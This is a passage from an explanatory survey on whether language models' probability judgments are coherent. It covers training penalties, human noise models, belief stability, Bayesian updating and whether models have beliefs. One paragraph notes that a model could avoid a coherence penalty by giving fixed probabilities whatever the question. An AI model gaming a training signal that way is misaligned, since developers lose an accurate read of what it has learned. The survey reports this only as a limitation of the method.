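Developers could train a model to give coherent answers instead of correcting its answers afterwards. Andrews proposes using the arbitrage profit as a penalty. A program generates a set of related events, such as rain tomorrow in Boston but not in New York, and scores the model's probabilities for them. The score doesn't depend on the outcomes, so developers can generate as many problems as they like. Andrews also suggests describing each problem in several ways, so that the model is penalized for conflicts between wordings, and having a second model look for problems that expose the first one's weaknesses.

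The bettor's stakes show how the penalty would change a model. If the model gives the three candidates probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, the bettor's best Dutch book is to sell it a third of a bet on each. Lowering any one of these probabilities by 0.01 would reduce the penalty by about 0.0033, so training would push all three down equally, even if only one was wrong.

A model can also avoid the penalty without learning anything. On the 14 questions about stock returns, it could give 0.25 to each single range, 0.5 to each pair and 0.75 to each triple, whatever the stock or the day. Andrews accepts that coherence is not enough for good behavior and proposes the penalty only as an addition to other training signals.

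Researchers who train probes have the same problem. *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* discusses a method that Collin Burns and colleagues published in 2022, which trains a probe without any labels. If the probe gives a statement q and its negation q′, the penalty is

(q + q′ − 1)² + min(q, q′)²

The first part measures incoherence, and a probe could make it zero by assigning 0.5 to every statement. The second part prevents this by penalizing uncertainty. It is 0.25 for the pair 0.5 and 0.5 but only 0.01 for 0.9 and 0.1. The penalty applies even when uncertainty is justified, as with a fair coin, where 0.5 and 0.5 are the right probabilities. It is also the same for 0.1 and 0.9 as for 0.9 and 0.1, so it doesn't indicate which of the two statements is true.

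Some measures of incoherence encourage confident answers when used alone. Suppose a probe's log-odds vary randomly by the same amount whatever the probability. This variation moves a probability of 0.5 much further than one of 0.9. The expected incoherence on a logarithmic measure is roughly proportional to p(1 − p), so it is only about a third as large at 0.9 as at 0.5. A developer who rewarded coherence on such a measure might therefore get an overconfident model instead of an uninformative one.

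An accuracy score guards against both problems, and it may produce some coherence by itself. Andrews cites a 2025 experiment by Nikhil Chandak and colleagues, who rewarded a model for accurate forecasts and found that it also became more coherent on Paleka and colleagues' checks. Yuan and colleagues saw the same effect when their model removed about half of the incoherence in sums without being penalized for it.

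Andrews and Sarkar suggest a different benefit, though they haven't tested it. A reward based on the arbitrage profit of a whole group of answers might teach their most coherent model to consider related events even when a user asks about only one. That model was almost perfectly coherent when it saw all the questions at once, so it seems able to work out how the events are related.

*Coherence Mechanisms for Provable Self-Improvement* (2025) applies projection to a whole model instead of a list of answers. It defines a coherent model as one that gives the same answer to equivalent inputs, and proves that the nearest such model is closer to an ideal coherent model than the original is. As with forecasts, the guarantee holds only on average, here over all inputs, so the answer to a particular input can still get worse.

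### Weighting a panel of models

No published study seems to have applied coherence weighting to a panel of language models. The closest work uses other evidence to decide which models to trust.

*Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) uses a method by the risk analyst Roger Cooke, which weights experts by how calibrated and informative they are on questions with known answers. On MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam, a panel of models weighted this way had a Brier score of 0.201 (lower is better), compared with 0.217 for a panel weighted by accuracy and 0.233 for the best single model. On the easier MMLU exam, a simple majority vote had the best Brier score.

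*Harnessing Consistency for Robust Test-Time LLM Ensemble* (2025) weights models without needing known answers, giving more weight to those that are confident and agree with the others. Because this measures consistency between models, it would favor a mistake that most of them share. Coherence weighting depends only on whether each model's own probability judgments are consistent with each other, so it could favor a model that disagrees with all the others.

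The 15 models that Andrews and Sarkar tested would make a reasonable first panel, because the more coherent ones also tended to be more accurate. The exponential weights from the human studies would give the most coherent model a weight of 0.98 and the least coherent 0.14, with β set to 10 and arbitrage profit as the distance. But the models' Brier scores were close together, so favoring some over others may not improve accuracy much. A panel's accuracy also depends on whether its members make different mistakes, which coherence doesn't measure. Strong weighting could leave too few influential models for their mistakes to cancel out, and Collins and colleagues found that the strongest weighting sometimes made human panels less accurate.

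### When adjustment should help most

Large coherence violations leave the most room for improvement. For the most coherent model that Andrews and Sarkar tested, adjustment guarantees a reduction in Brier score of at most about 0.000004 at the model's average arbitrage profit. For the least coherent model, the guaranteed reduction is between 0.003 and 0.04.

Coherence adjustment also removes little of the error when related answers share a mistake. Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.5. One model gives the event and its complement 0.55 each, and another gives them 0.8 and 0.3. Both pairs add up to 1.1, and adjustment lowers the total squared error by 0.005 in both cases. That is all of the first model's error but only 4% of the second's, because both of the second model's answers reflect the mistaken belief that the event is likely.

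Coherence adjustment also works better when the forecaster knows how reliable each answer is. Averaging an original forecast equally with the one implied by its complement improves on the original only if the complement's Brier score is worse by less than half the mean squared gap between the two forecasts. For GPT-5.1 on ForecastBench, the complement's score was worse by 0.0248 and half the mean squared gap was 0.0234, so the condition narrowly failed. Giving the complement a weight of only 24% would have lowered the Brier score from the original's 0.1517 to about 0.1491, an improvement of 1.7%. But that weight is the best one in hindsight, and a forecaster would have to estimate it from earlier questions with known outcomes.

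*How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* derives the right weights for the case where each estimate is the share of successes in some number of independent trials. The most likely coherent probabilities then come from weighting each estimate by its number of trials. Suppose one expert sees an event happen in 60 of 100 trials, and another sees it fail to happen in 6 of 10. The first gives the event a probability of 0.6, and the second gives its complement 0.6. Adjusting both estimates equally gives the event 0.5, but pooling the trials gives 64 out of 110, or 0.58. Repeated runs of a language model fit this case poorly, because their errors aren't independent.

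Reliability measured on one model may not apply to another. When Joy rebuilt answers from broader categories, Jev became less accurate and Laya more accurate on all three datasets, so a weight that suited one would have been wrong for the other. A change can also make a model's answers more accurate but its probabilities less reliable. On one dataset, rebuilding raised Laya's accuracy by 9.2 percentage points but also raised its calibration error from 0.046 to 0.124.

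## Random variation, systematic distortion and unstable beliefs

Incoherent answers can have several causes, and the best way to correct them depends on the cause. A model may have coherent credences but report them with random errors. It may distort them systematically, for example by pulling every number towards 0.5. Or its credences may change with irrelevant details of the prompt.

### How to tell the causes apart

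Suppose a model's underlying credences in the three candidates are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If it reports them with random errors, the reports will add up to more than 1 in some runs and less than 1 in others. Asking each question many times and averaging the answers brings the total close to 1.

Averaging does not remove a regular distortion. However often researchers repeat the questions, the average total settles at a number other than 1, such as 1.08. But because the distortion is regular, a formula that fits one group of questions should also predict the errors in other groups.

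Researchers can test whether credences depend on context by asking the same question with and without an irrelevant detail and comparing the average answers. A model might give candidates A, B and C probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 when the user mentions feeling optimistic, and 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 otherwise. Both sets are coherent because each adds up to 1. But if the user mentions feeling optimistic only when asking about A, the answers are 0.7, 0.3 and 0.3, which add up to 1.3.

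For at least some models, chance isn't the main cause of incoherence. GPT-OSS-120B's answers rarely changed when Andrews and Sarkar repeated a question, but irrelevant remarks made its answers much less coherent. Potash found that some models' answers remained incoherent when averaged over different wordings, which could mean either a systematic distortion or mistakes about particular problems.

### How noise can bias an average

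One might expect random errors to cancel out on average. Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, show that they can instead push averages in a predictable direction. In their model, a person estimates the chance of rain by going through remembered days and counting the rainy ones, but misreads each day with probability d. If it rained on a share P of the days, the person correctly counts P(1 − d) of them as rainy and wrongly adds (1 − P)d, so the average estimate is

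(1 − 2d)P + d

If d is 0.1, the average estimate is 0.14 for an event with a probability of 0.05, 0.86 for one with a probability of 0.95, and 0.5 for one with a probability of 0.5. When rain is rare, there are many more dry days to misread as rainy than rainy days to misread as dry, so its probability is overestimated on average.

For an event and its negation, the two distortions cancel and the estimates add up to 1 on average, so a researcher who checks only such pairs will miss the distortion. For n outcomes, exactly one of which must happen, the average total is 1 + (n − 2)d. With d at 0.1, the average total is 1.1 for three outcomes and 1.8 for ten.

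Costello and Watts test the model with combinations of probabilities that should equal zero. Each probability that one adds brings in an extra d, and each one that one subtracts takes a d away:

| Combination | Average under the noise model |
|---|---|
| P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) | 0 |
| P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B) | d |
| P(A and not B) + P(B and not A) + P(A and B) − P(A or B) | 2d |

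They asked people how likely a random day in Ireland was to be, for example, cloudy, cold, or both. In an experiment with 83 people, the combination in the top row averaged 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 100. But individual answers were far from coherent, and people rated "A and B" as more likely than A or B alone in 49% of cases. In another experiment, with 66 people, the combinations that should equal d had similar averages, and those that should equal 2d averaged about twice as much.

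However, the fit wasn't as good as Costello and Watts suggest. In the experiment with 66 people, the top row averaged −3.9, and another combination that should average zero averaged 3.8. Costello and Watts pooled the two and reported an average of −0.01. If one treats the 594 values of each combination as independent, both averages are more than three standard errors from zero. A later version of the model allows for such deviations by assuming more noise in judgments that involve "and" or "or".

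### The Bayesian Sampler

Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, explain the same pattern without any misreading. In their model, a person remembers or imagines N cases and counts the number S in which the event happens. Simply reporting S/N would often be rash, since after a single case the answer would always be 0 or 1. The person therefore acts as if they had already seen the event happen β times and fail to happen β times, and reports

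(S + β)/(N + 2β)

In statistical terms, β is the weight of a prior that favors neither outcome. If the event's underlying probability is P, the average report is

N/(N + 2β) × P + β/(N + 2β)

This is the noise model's formula with d = β/(N + 2β). Average answers about single events, or about events joined by "and" or "or", therefore can't show which model is right.

In the Bayesian Sampler, incoherence is a side effect of making cautious estimates from small samples. Suppose someone imagines one throw, in which the ball hits a coconut and knocks it off its stick. With β = 1, they assign a probability of 2/3 to hitting the coconut, 2/3 to hitting it and knocking it off, and 1/3 to hitting it without knocking it off. The last two should add up to the first, but they add up to 1. After one imaginary throw, 2/3 is a more sensible estimate than certainty. Zhu and colleagues argue that people who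 rely on small samples do well to give up some coherence for more accurate estimates.

The two models differ in how they explain judgments of conditional probability. In the noise model, people divide one noisy count by another, while in the Bayesian Sampler they estimate a conditional probability as they would any other. To compare the models, Zhu and colleagues asked 59 students about two pairs of closely related descriptions of English weather: "icy" and "frosty", which are rare, and "normal" and "typical", which are common. For four combinations involving conditional probabilities, the noise model predicts averages of zero, while the Bayesian Sampler predicts positive averages for the rare pair and negative ones for the common pair. Of the eight averages, four for each pair, seven differed from zero in the direction that the Bayesian Sampler predicts.

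The Bayesian Sampler also best fitted the average answers of 40 of the 59 students, and of 52 of the 84 people in another experiment with less closely related events. The evidence was more mixed when Zhu and colleagues fitted individual answers, because the noise model did about as well or better when allowed large samples. The poker study described earlier used the Bayesian Sampler to simulate the economists, and in it Zhu and colleagues say that the model is sufficient to explain their results but may not be necessary.

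Sampling can also make answers depend on context, because the wording of a question affects which cases come to mind. People give different probabilities to someone "being a lawyer" and to the same person "being a tax, corporate, patent, or other type of lawyer". *The samplr package*, a paper on software for simulating such judgments, describes how people give lower probabilities when a question lists unlikely examples. No single value of d can correct these errors, because they depend on the examples.

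### Which correction works best

Suppose the model with credences of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 works like the Bayesian Sampler, with ten samples per question and β = 1. If the three candidates win in 5, 3 and 2 of their samples, it reports 6/12, 4/12 and 3/12, which add up to 1.083. Someone who knows N and β can undo the shrinkage by multiplying each report by 12, subtracting 1 and dividing by 10:

| Candidate | Underlying credence | Report | Nearest coherent judgment | Shrinkage undone |
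|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.472 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.333 | 0.306 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.250 | 0.222 | 0.2 |

Least squares subtracts 0.028 from every report, including A's, which was already correct. It removes about 64% of the total squared error relative to the underlying credences, while undoing the shrinkage removes all of it.

This comparison makes the second method look better than it usually would, because the samples happened to match the credences exactly. Ten samples for candidate A could easily include 3 or 7 wins instead of 5. Averaged over all possible samples, the total squared error is about 0.047 for the reports, 0.030 for the nearest coherent judgments and 0.062 after undoing the shrinkage. Undoing the shrinkage makes a single set of answers worse because it also magnifies the random errors by a fifth.

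Averaging repeated answers reduces the random errors but not the distortion. In this example, undoing the shrinkage and then moving to the nearest coherent judgments starts to work better than least squares alone at about ten sets of answers.

Unlike least squares, undoing the shrinkage is also not guaranteed to lower the total squared error. If shrinkage caused all the incoherence in the forecaster's original 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, then d is 0.2 and the underlying credences are 0.5, 0.333 and 0.167. If C wins, switching to these credences raises the total squared error from 0.90 to 1.06, while least squares lowers it to 0.89.

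The ForecastBench results in the previous section suggest that shrinkage wasn't the main cause of GPT-5.1's incoherence. Yuan and colleagues found that moving the forecasts away from 0.5 made them less coherent. If shrinkage had been the main cause, this should have made them more coherent.

### An early test on language models

In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) looked for the human pattern in GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Meta's LLaMA-2. They used 24 pairs of events, half about the weather in England on a random day in 2025 and half about politics and society, such as whether Britain and Greece would have left the EU by 2025. For each pair of events, A and B, the models judged the probability of A, B, "A and B", "A or B", "A and not B" and "B and not A". Zhu and Griffiths asked every question five times at a temperature of 1.

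The models' errors followed the human pattern. Combinations with more added than subtracted probabilities were further above zero, and the larger models' results were closer to zero than the smaller models'. Repeated answers varied most when their average was near 0.5 and least when it was near 0 or 1.

The Bayesian Sampler predicts this variation, because the variance of its reports, NP(1 − P)/(N + 2β)², is highest when P is 0.5. In Costello and Watts' original model, a person goes through every memory each time, so the variance is the same for all events. But a noise model that draws a sample of memories also produces more variation near 0.5, and Zhu and Griffiths accept that they can't tell from their results which explanation is right. They prefer the Bayesian Sampler because they conjecture that learning to predict the next word amounts to a kind of Bayesian inference.

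Zhu and Griffiths point out that a model answering 0.5 to every question would produce a similar pattern of errors. Its answers would be perfectly stable, because repeating the question, rewording it or adding an irrelevant remark would not change them. But they would be very incoherent, since they would give the three candidates a total probability of 1.5.

A less extreme model could answer 0.5 to a random 20% of questions and give coherent answers to the rest. Its average answer would be 0.8P + 0.1, the same as in the noise model with d at 0.1. The averages alone therefore don't show whether a model slightly distorts every credence, since it may instead default to 0.5 when it has no estimate. The individual answers would help distinguish the two, because defaults are exactly 0.5, while shrinkage moves a credence of 0.05 only to about 0.14.

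### Whether a belief survives other beliefs

In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) ask whether a model keeps a belief when it considers other claims that it doesn't reject. For example, a model might give equal support to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway". If it also finds "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible, its belief about Oslo is more fragile than its belief about Paris.

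They tested 12 open models from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The statements were about the locations of cities, the uses of drugs and the meanings of words. Some were true, some were false, and some were about invented things, such as a city called Norminsk. Dies and colleagues measured stability in four steps:

1. A probe uses the model's activations to estimate the probabilities that a statement is true, false or neither. The model believes the statement if "true" is the most likely of the three, and rejects it if "false" is.
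2. The lowest probability of "true" among all the believed statements becomes the threshold for belief, t.
3. For each belief P and every other statement x that the model doesn't reject, the researchers give the model the sentence "Given x, P". Another probe estimates the probability that this sentence is true.
4. The graded stability of P is the share of these statements x for which the probability stays above t.

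A belief that stays above the threshold for 880 out of 1,000 other statements has a graded stability of 0.88. The typical model averaged 0.88 for cities, 0.71 for drugs and 0.74 for words. A belief's own probability explained less than half of the variation in its stability.

Most of the pairs combine unrelated statements, such as the locations of two different cities, so x should hardly affect the probability of P. Low stability therefore seems to come mostly from sensitivity to irrelevant context, although errors in the probes could explain some of it.

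Dies and colleagues also checked whether the probabilities for P, x and "Given x, P" were coherent. For every model and subject, at most 0.21% of pairs were exactly coherent. But the root-mean-square change needed to make them coherent was usually small, with medians of 0.015 for cities, 0.052 for drugs and 0.062 for words.

Exact coherence is an especially strict standard here. One rule is that "Given x, P" can't be more likely to be false than P is. The probe often gives a believed statement almost no chance of being false, so even a small probability that the conditional is false breaks the rule. Some of the incoherence may also come from using separate probes for single statements and conditionals. But the test covers only one pair at a time, so it can miss conflicts among larger groups of beliefs.

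The rule for conditionals treats "neither" as a third truth value and, unlike the ordinary rule, doesn't multiply probabilities. The coherent set is therefore convex, so each set of measurements has a single nearest coherent point.

### Beliefs under challenge

Dies and colleagues tested whether less stable beliefs change more easily in conversation by pairing beliefs that had almost the same probability but different stability. Each model had 276 to 356 pairs per subject. They asked the model whether each statement was true or false, then challenged its answer three times with remarks such as "Are you sure about that?" They measured the average change in the probability of the model's original answer from one reply to the next.

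The less stable beliefs moved more on average in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject. The median differences were small, at 0.011 for cities, 0.026 for drugs and 0.022 for words. The 95% confidence interval was entirely above zero in 11 combinations, entirely below zero in one, and included zero in the other 24. The 36 results aren't independent, because they come from the same 12 models and three sets of statements. The measure counts movement in either direction, so a model that became more confident after a challenge would count as having moved.

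This experiment doesn't test whether less coherent beliefs move more. Dies and colleagues compared beliefs by graded stability and used distance from coherence only to check their measurements. The averages by subject are also inconclusive. Beliefs about cities were the most coherent and the most stable, but beliefs about words were slightly more stable than beliefs about drugs despite being less coherent. A direct test would match beliefs on probability, as this experiment did, and then compare those far from coherence with those close to it.

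### Drift without new evidence

A change in credence is a sign of instability only if the evidence doesn't justify it. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) told models to answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, with all the earlier answers in view. A model's own answers are not new evidence about the question, so its probabilities shouldn't move in any predictable direction.

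Statisticians call this requirement the martingale property. If a model now gives an option a probability of 0.6, the average of its possible later probabilities must also be 0.6. The probability may move to 0.7 half the time and 0.5 the other half, but if it always moves to 0.7, the model should have given 0.7 at the start.

Llama-3.1-8B broke this rule on a commonsense question. Its average probabilities drifted over about the first five answers and then settled, although the probabilities of the options added up to 1 at every step. They were therefore coherent throughout but unstable at first, the opposite of the model that always gives 0.5.

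The later probabilities were more stable but not more accurate. On a benchmark of commonsense questions, Llama was right 78.0% of the time when asked directly and only 50.0% when Kim and colleagues used its long sequences of answers. The instructions may partly explain the gap, because their example sequence of mixed letters could have encouraged the model to vary its answers, though Kim and colleagues think the models used the example only to learn the format.

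Starting the sequence with a few answers that the model had given when asked separately reduced the drift. With five such answers, accuracy on the commonsense questions returned to 78.0%. Training the model so that its early probabilities matched its later ones also reduced the drift. But less drift didn't always mean better calibration. On a benchmark of science questions, the trained model's calibration error was 0.194 with one starting answer and 0.085 with five, compared with 0.125 when the original model was asked directly.

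### Updating on evidence

When there is new evidence, Bayes' theorem determines how much a credence should change. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, compare this amount with how much models actually change their probabilities. In one of their examples, a speaker is about to name a favorite author, and the evidence is the remark "I prefer reading social observers." For each pair of authors, such as Jane Austen and William Shakespeare, they calculate two numbers:

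- The expected update is the logarithm of how many times more likely the model finds the remark from someone who prefers Austen than from someone who prefers Shakespeare.
- The observed update is how much the log-odds of Austen over Shakespeare rise after the remark.

For a perfect Bayesian, the two are always equal. The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between them, calculated here across 6,460 combinations of evidence, context and pairs of options. It ranged from 0.477 to 0.743 among the smallest and largest models in five families. The coefficient rose with model size, and its correlation with the logarithm of the number of parameters was 0.906. The models had at most about 15 billion parameters and were trained only to predict text.

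All the models changed their probabilities too little. Suppose a model thinks someone is equally likely to prefer Austen or Shakespeare, and finds the remark four times as likely from someone who prefers Austen as from someone who prefers Shakespeare. After seeing the remark, it should give Austen an 80% chance of being the preferred author of the two. The largest model, Qwen 2.5 with 14.8 billion parameters, had a slope of observed against expected updates of 0.482, which would give Austen 66%. The lowest slope, 0.295, would give her 60%. Early research on human judgment also found that people revise their probabilities too little in response to new data.

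The coefficient can't detect this problem, because a model that always made half the correct update would have a perfect correlation of 1. The low slopes may exaggerate the problem, because random errors in the measured likelihoods would flatten the slope even if a model updated correctly. The probabilities are assigned to strings of words, so they also depend on how natural the wording is.

In an earlier test, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr found no improvement in Bayesian consistency from GPT-3.5 to the larger GPT-4. Imran and colleagues suggest that this is because the test measured the size of the errors, which may penalize models that make more confident predictions.

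## Whether incoherence shows that a model has no beliefs

Language models' incoherent answers might seem to show that the models have no beliefs at all. The argument has three premises:

1. Anything that has credences is at least roughly coherent.
2. Language models' answers are far from coherent.
3. The answers faithfully report whatever credences the models have.

The argument that a model has no credences because its answers are incoherent has three premises: any credences it had would be roughly coherent, its answers would report them faithfully, and its answers are far from coherent. The argument is valid, but all three premises are open to doubt.

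### Why belief might require coherence

The philosophers Donald Davidson and David Lewis asked how we could work out what a stranger believes from their words and actions. Suppose a speaker of an unknown language says the same sentence whenever it rains. We can guess that it means "it's raining" only if we assume that the speaker usually notices the weather and doesn't also believe that it is dry. Davidson concluded that we can attribute beliefs to people only if we treat their beliefs as largely true and consistent. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) explain in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that, for Davidson, isolated "beliefs" that didn't fit together wouldn't really be beliefs.

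Philosophers call this general approach interpretationism. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, quote a recent definition by Goldstein and Lederman, according to which a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has them.

Incoherent credences make such predictions difficult. Suppose the forecaster who gives candidates A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 is offered a bet that costs 40 cents and pays $1 if A wins. The forecaster should buy the bet if we go by the 0.5 for A, but should refuse it if we go by the other two probabilities, which leave only 0.3 for A.

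Herrmann and Levinstein apply similar ideas to representations inside a language model, such as those that researchers look for with probes. They propose four standards for calling a representation belief-like:

- Accuracy: it is mostly right about things the model should know.
- Coherence: it obeys the rules of logic and probability, doesn't depend on wording, and also covers combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author".
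- Uniformity: it works the same way for different subjects.
- Use: the model relies on it to determine what to write.

A representation can meet each standard more or less fully. Other things being equal, the more coherent it is, the more sense it makes to call it belief-like.

### People are incoherent too

Some of the intelligence analysts described earlier gave probabilities that added up to 1.77 on average instead of 1. This implies an average arbitrage profit of at least 0.19, close to the 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, the least coherent of the 15 models that Andrews and Sarkar tested. The analysts' figure might have been higher if they had judged 14 events, as Mistral did, instead of four, because adding events can't lower the profit. Yet nobody would conclude that the analysts had no beliefs about the detainee.

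The comparison shows only that incoherent probability judgments aren't enough to rule out beliefs in Mistral. It doesn't show that Mistral has beliefs, as intelligence analysts do, because for the analysts we have plenty of other evidence.

A defender of the argument could reply that belief requires only rough coherence, but it's hard to say how much incoherence is too much. If the limit were an arbitrage profit of 0.01, GPT-OSS-120B would have beliefs when Andrews and Sarkar asked their standard questions, but would lose them when a user mentioned a gut feeling. A model could also lose its beliefs because a researcher asked it more questions. Herrmann and Levinstein avoid this problem by treating coherence as a matter of degree, but then incoherence can only make it less appropriate to say that a model has beliefs.

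If having beliefs required full coherence, no one would have any. Dragonevskiy (2026) points out in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* that any person or model with limited time can be coherent only up to a point.

### Beliefs in fragments

Someone's beliefs might also be divided into fragments that are each coherent but don't fit together. In 1982 Lewis gave an example from his own life. He used to think that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railroad ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These beliefs can't all be true, but he relied on different ones on different occasions.

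Dragonevskiy shows how training could produce something similar in a language model. Suppose half of the writers in a training text assert a claim and half deny it, with 80% of formal passages coming from writers who assert it and 80% of informal passages from writers who deny it. A model that predicts this text perfectly will give the claim a probability of 0.8 after a formal question and 0.2 after an informal one. A bettor who sells half a bet at the first price and buys half a bet at the second is certain to make 0.3. Training on more text of the same kind won't remove the incoherence, because the model already predicts such text perfectly.

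One could object that the model is right to take style into account, since style in the training text is evidence of what the writer will say. Dragonevskiy replies that a user's choice of style isn't evidence about whether the claim is true. The model's answer is therefore a poor estimate of how likely the claim is to be true, even though it is right as a prediction of the text.

Real models show a similar pattern. Dragonevskiy asked Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, about the same claims in Russian, with "yes" or "no" as the answer, and in English, with "true" or "false". The average arbitrage profit was 0.064, which means the two probabilities differed by about 13 percentage points on average. They differed by more than 50 points for 13% of the claims.

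However, a researcher who treated every answer as a separate fragment would never find any incoherence, because any single probability from 0 to 1 is coherent on its own. Fragments help to explain a model's answers only if researchers can identify them in advance, for example by language, and use them to predict further answers.

It is also unclear which entity holds the beliefs. Smolin and Wilder distinguish the underlying model from a single conversation with it and from a character that it plays. If each conversation is a separate believer, two conversations can give conflicting answers while each is coherent. Smolin and Wilder investigated this by letting models begin reasoning about a case, then continuing from the same point several times and asking for the models' beliefs separately in each continuation. The beliefs changed meaningfully as the models reasoned, so it is sometimes useful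 to treat a conversation's beliefs as distinct from the underlying model's.

### Are language models subject to the rules of rationality?

*Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) asks whether the rules of rationality apply to language models. A person with contradictory beliefs breaks these rules and is irrational, whereas a toaster is arational because the rules don't apply to it.

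One argument is that the answer depends on what a model's internal states are for. A belief is defective if it is false, but imagining something false, such as being the head chef at a French restaurant, isn't a mistake. A model that has only learned to predict text is supposed to match its training data, so an internal picture of the world that is false but predicts the text well isn't defective. On this view, none of the model's states are beliefs, however coherent they are. There is also little reason to demand coherence from the model, because the writers it learned from contradict one another.

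Developers usually train such a model further by rewarding answers that human raters prefer, and raters can reward truthfulness. Hofweber and colleagues argue that this training can make truth part of what the model's internal states are for. Those states could then be beliefs, and the accuracy argument for coherence would apply to them as it does to people's beliefs. They acknowledge the objection that raters can only reward what they believe to be true.

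Herrmann and Levinstein reject a related argument, that a system trained to predict words can't have beliefs because prediction is all it does. They point out that evolution favored people who reproduced, yet people track the truth in at least some areas. Hofweber and colleagues could accept this and still deny that a purely predictive model has beliefs, because they think an accurate picture of the world isn't a belief if its only purpose is to predict text. The two sides disagree about whether to define beliefs by their purpose or by what they do, and measuring a model's coherence can't resolve that.

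For models that do have beliefs, Hofweber and colleagues propose a definition of credence that doesn't require coherence. As in the method described earlier, they divide the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no", but they also count longer replies that agree or disagree, such as "I couldn't agree more". They leave out replies that express a degree of confidence, such as "I am quite sure", which Keeling and Street consider relevant.

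This definition does not require a model's credences in a claim and its negation to add up to 1. Hofweber and colleagues treat adding up to 1 as a rule a rational believer should follow. A model that breaks the rule could therefore be irrational and still have credences, which contradicts the premise that anything with credences is roughly coherent.

It can be hard to tell whether an incoherent model is irrational. If it learned from contradictory text before developers rewarded it for truthfulness, it might contradict itself because it is irrational or because it learned the text well. Hofweber and colleagues suggest training models on text whose coherence researchers control. They report that in a related experiment, a model's probabilities seemed to track how incoherent its training text was.

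### What a failed coherence test refutes

The premise that models' answers are far from coherent holds only for some models and some ways of asking. Average arbitrage profits differed about a hundredfold between models, and asking related questions together removed almost all of the best model's incoherence. Matta and colleagues point out that even clearly incoherent answers refute only the joint assumption that a model's beliefs are coherent and that its answers report them faithfully. At least one part of this assumption is false, but the test doesn't show which.

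How much we should learn about a model's beliefs from incoherent answers depends on how much we already trusted its answers to reflect them. Suppose we think there is a 50% chance that the model's credences are coherent and, independently, a 30% chance that its answers are faithful. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the answers will be incoherent unless both are true. Once we see that the answers are incoherent, the chance that the credences are coherent falls to 0.35/0.85, or 41%. If we had been 90% sure that the answers were faithful, that chance would have fallen to 0.05/0.55, or 9%. Even a proof that the credences were incoherent wouldn't show that the model had none, unless credences have to be coherent.

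Matta and colleagues propose testing faithfulness separately, by checking whether a measure of confidence changes when researchers reword the question or the answer. If it doesn't change and the numbers are still incoherent, they attribute the incoherence to the model's beliefs. But none of their three measures clearly passed. Confidence based on repeated sampling changed by an average of 0.163 between two wordings of a question. The other two changed much less, but only because they were usually close to 0 or 1. They could also give completely different scores to two answers with the same meaning.

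Passing these checks wouldn't prove that a measure was faithful either. A model might move every credence towards 0.5 by the same formula, as people do according to the Bayesian Sampler theory. It would then give the same number for every wording but still misreport its credences.

Mistakes in the procedure can also look like incoherence. Dragonevskiy had to discard a first set of results because the Cyrillic letter for one of the answer options was also the first token of the Russian word for "true", which inverted the answers. A coherence test that compared the probabilities assigned to the same claim in different formats exposed the mistake.

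The cause of the incoherence may not matter in practice. Matta and colleagues note that whether a model's beliefs are incoherent or its answers misreport them, its stated probabilities are unsuitable for any use that requires coherence.

### Do models act on the probabilities they state?

Another way to test whether a model's answers reflect its beliefs is to compare them with its decisions. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) did this with four medical tasks in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*. Two tasks used real patient data on heart disease and diabetes, and two used an expert's statistical models of fever and crying in children. The researchers tested GPT-5 (with high and with minimal reasoning), DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout.

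For each task, Yamin and colleagues ran 200 cases five times each. They asked a model for the probability that the patient had the condition. In a separate session, they asked it to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

If a model's stated probability includes all its information about a patient's condition, its diagnosis shouldn't provide any more. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of having a disease and diagnoses it in 40 of them. If 20 of those 40 have the disease but only 10 of the other 60 do, the model's diagnoses used information that its stated probabilities left out. The 30% could still be calibrated, because 30 of the 100 patients have the disease.

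All 16 combinations of model and task failed this test, though often by a small margin. In some, knowing the patient's true condition improved predictions of the model's decision by less than 1%. The largest improvement was 23%, for DeepSeek on fever. When Yamin and colleagues also controlled for the details given to the model, the improvement remained statistically significant in 12 of the 16.

Random errors in the stated probabilities could explain some of these failures. When Yamin and colleagues repeated a question, the answers had an average standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. If a model has a single credence but reports it with errors that large, its decisions will contain information that its reports lack.

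They also tested whether a model is more likely to diagnose a condition when it states a higher probability for that condition. When the choice was between diagnosing the condition and ruling it out, this held for every combination of model and condition except Llama on diabetes. There were more exceptions when the model could also defer, though GPT-5 with high reasoning had none.

Finally, they used the rule of total probability to check whether the stated probabilities were coherent. All the models were usually much less coherent than a simple statistical model trained on the same data, and none was consistently better than the others. The models whose decisions best matched their stated probabilities weren't necessarily the most coherent. This is further evidence against the first premise, because a model's stated probabilities can match its decisions well without being coherent.

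These tests can rule out a stated probability as the credence behind a decision, but they can't confirm it. For example, a program that chose its diagnoses and probabilities at random would pass the first test.

### One number behind many answers

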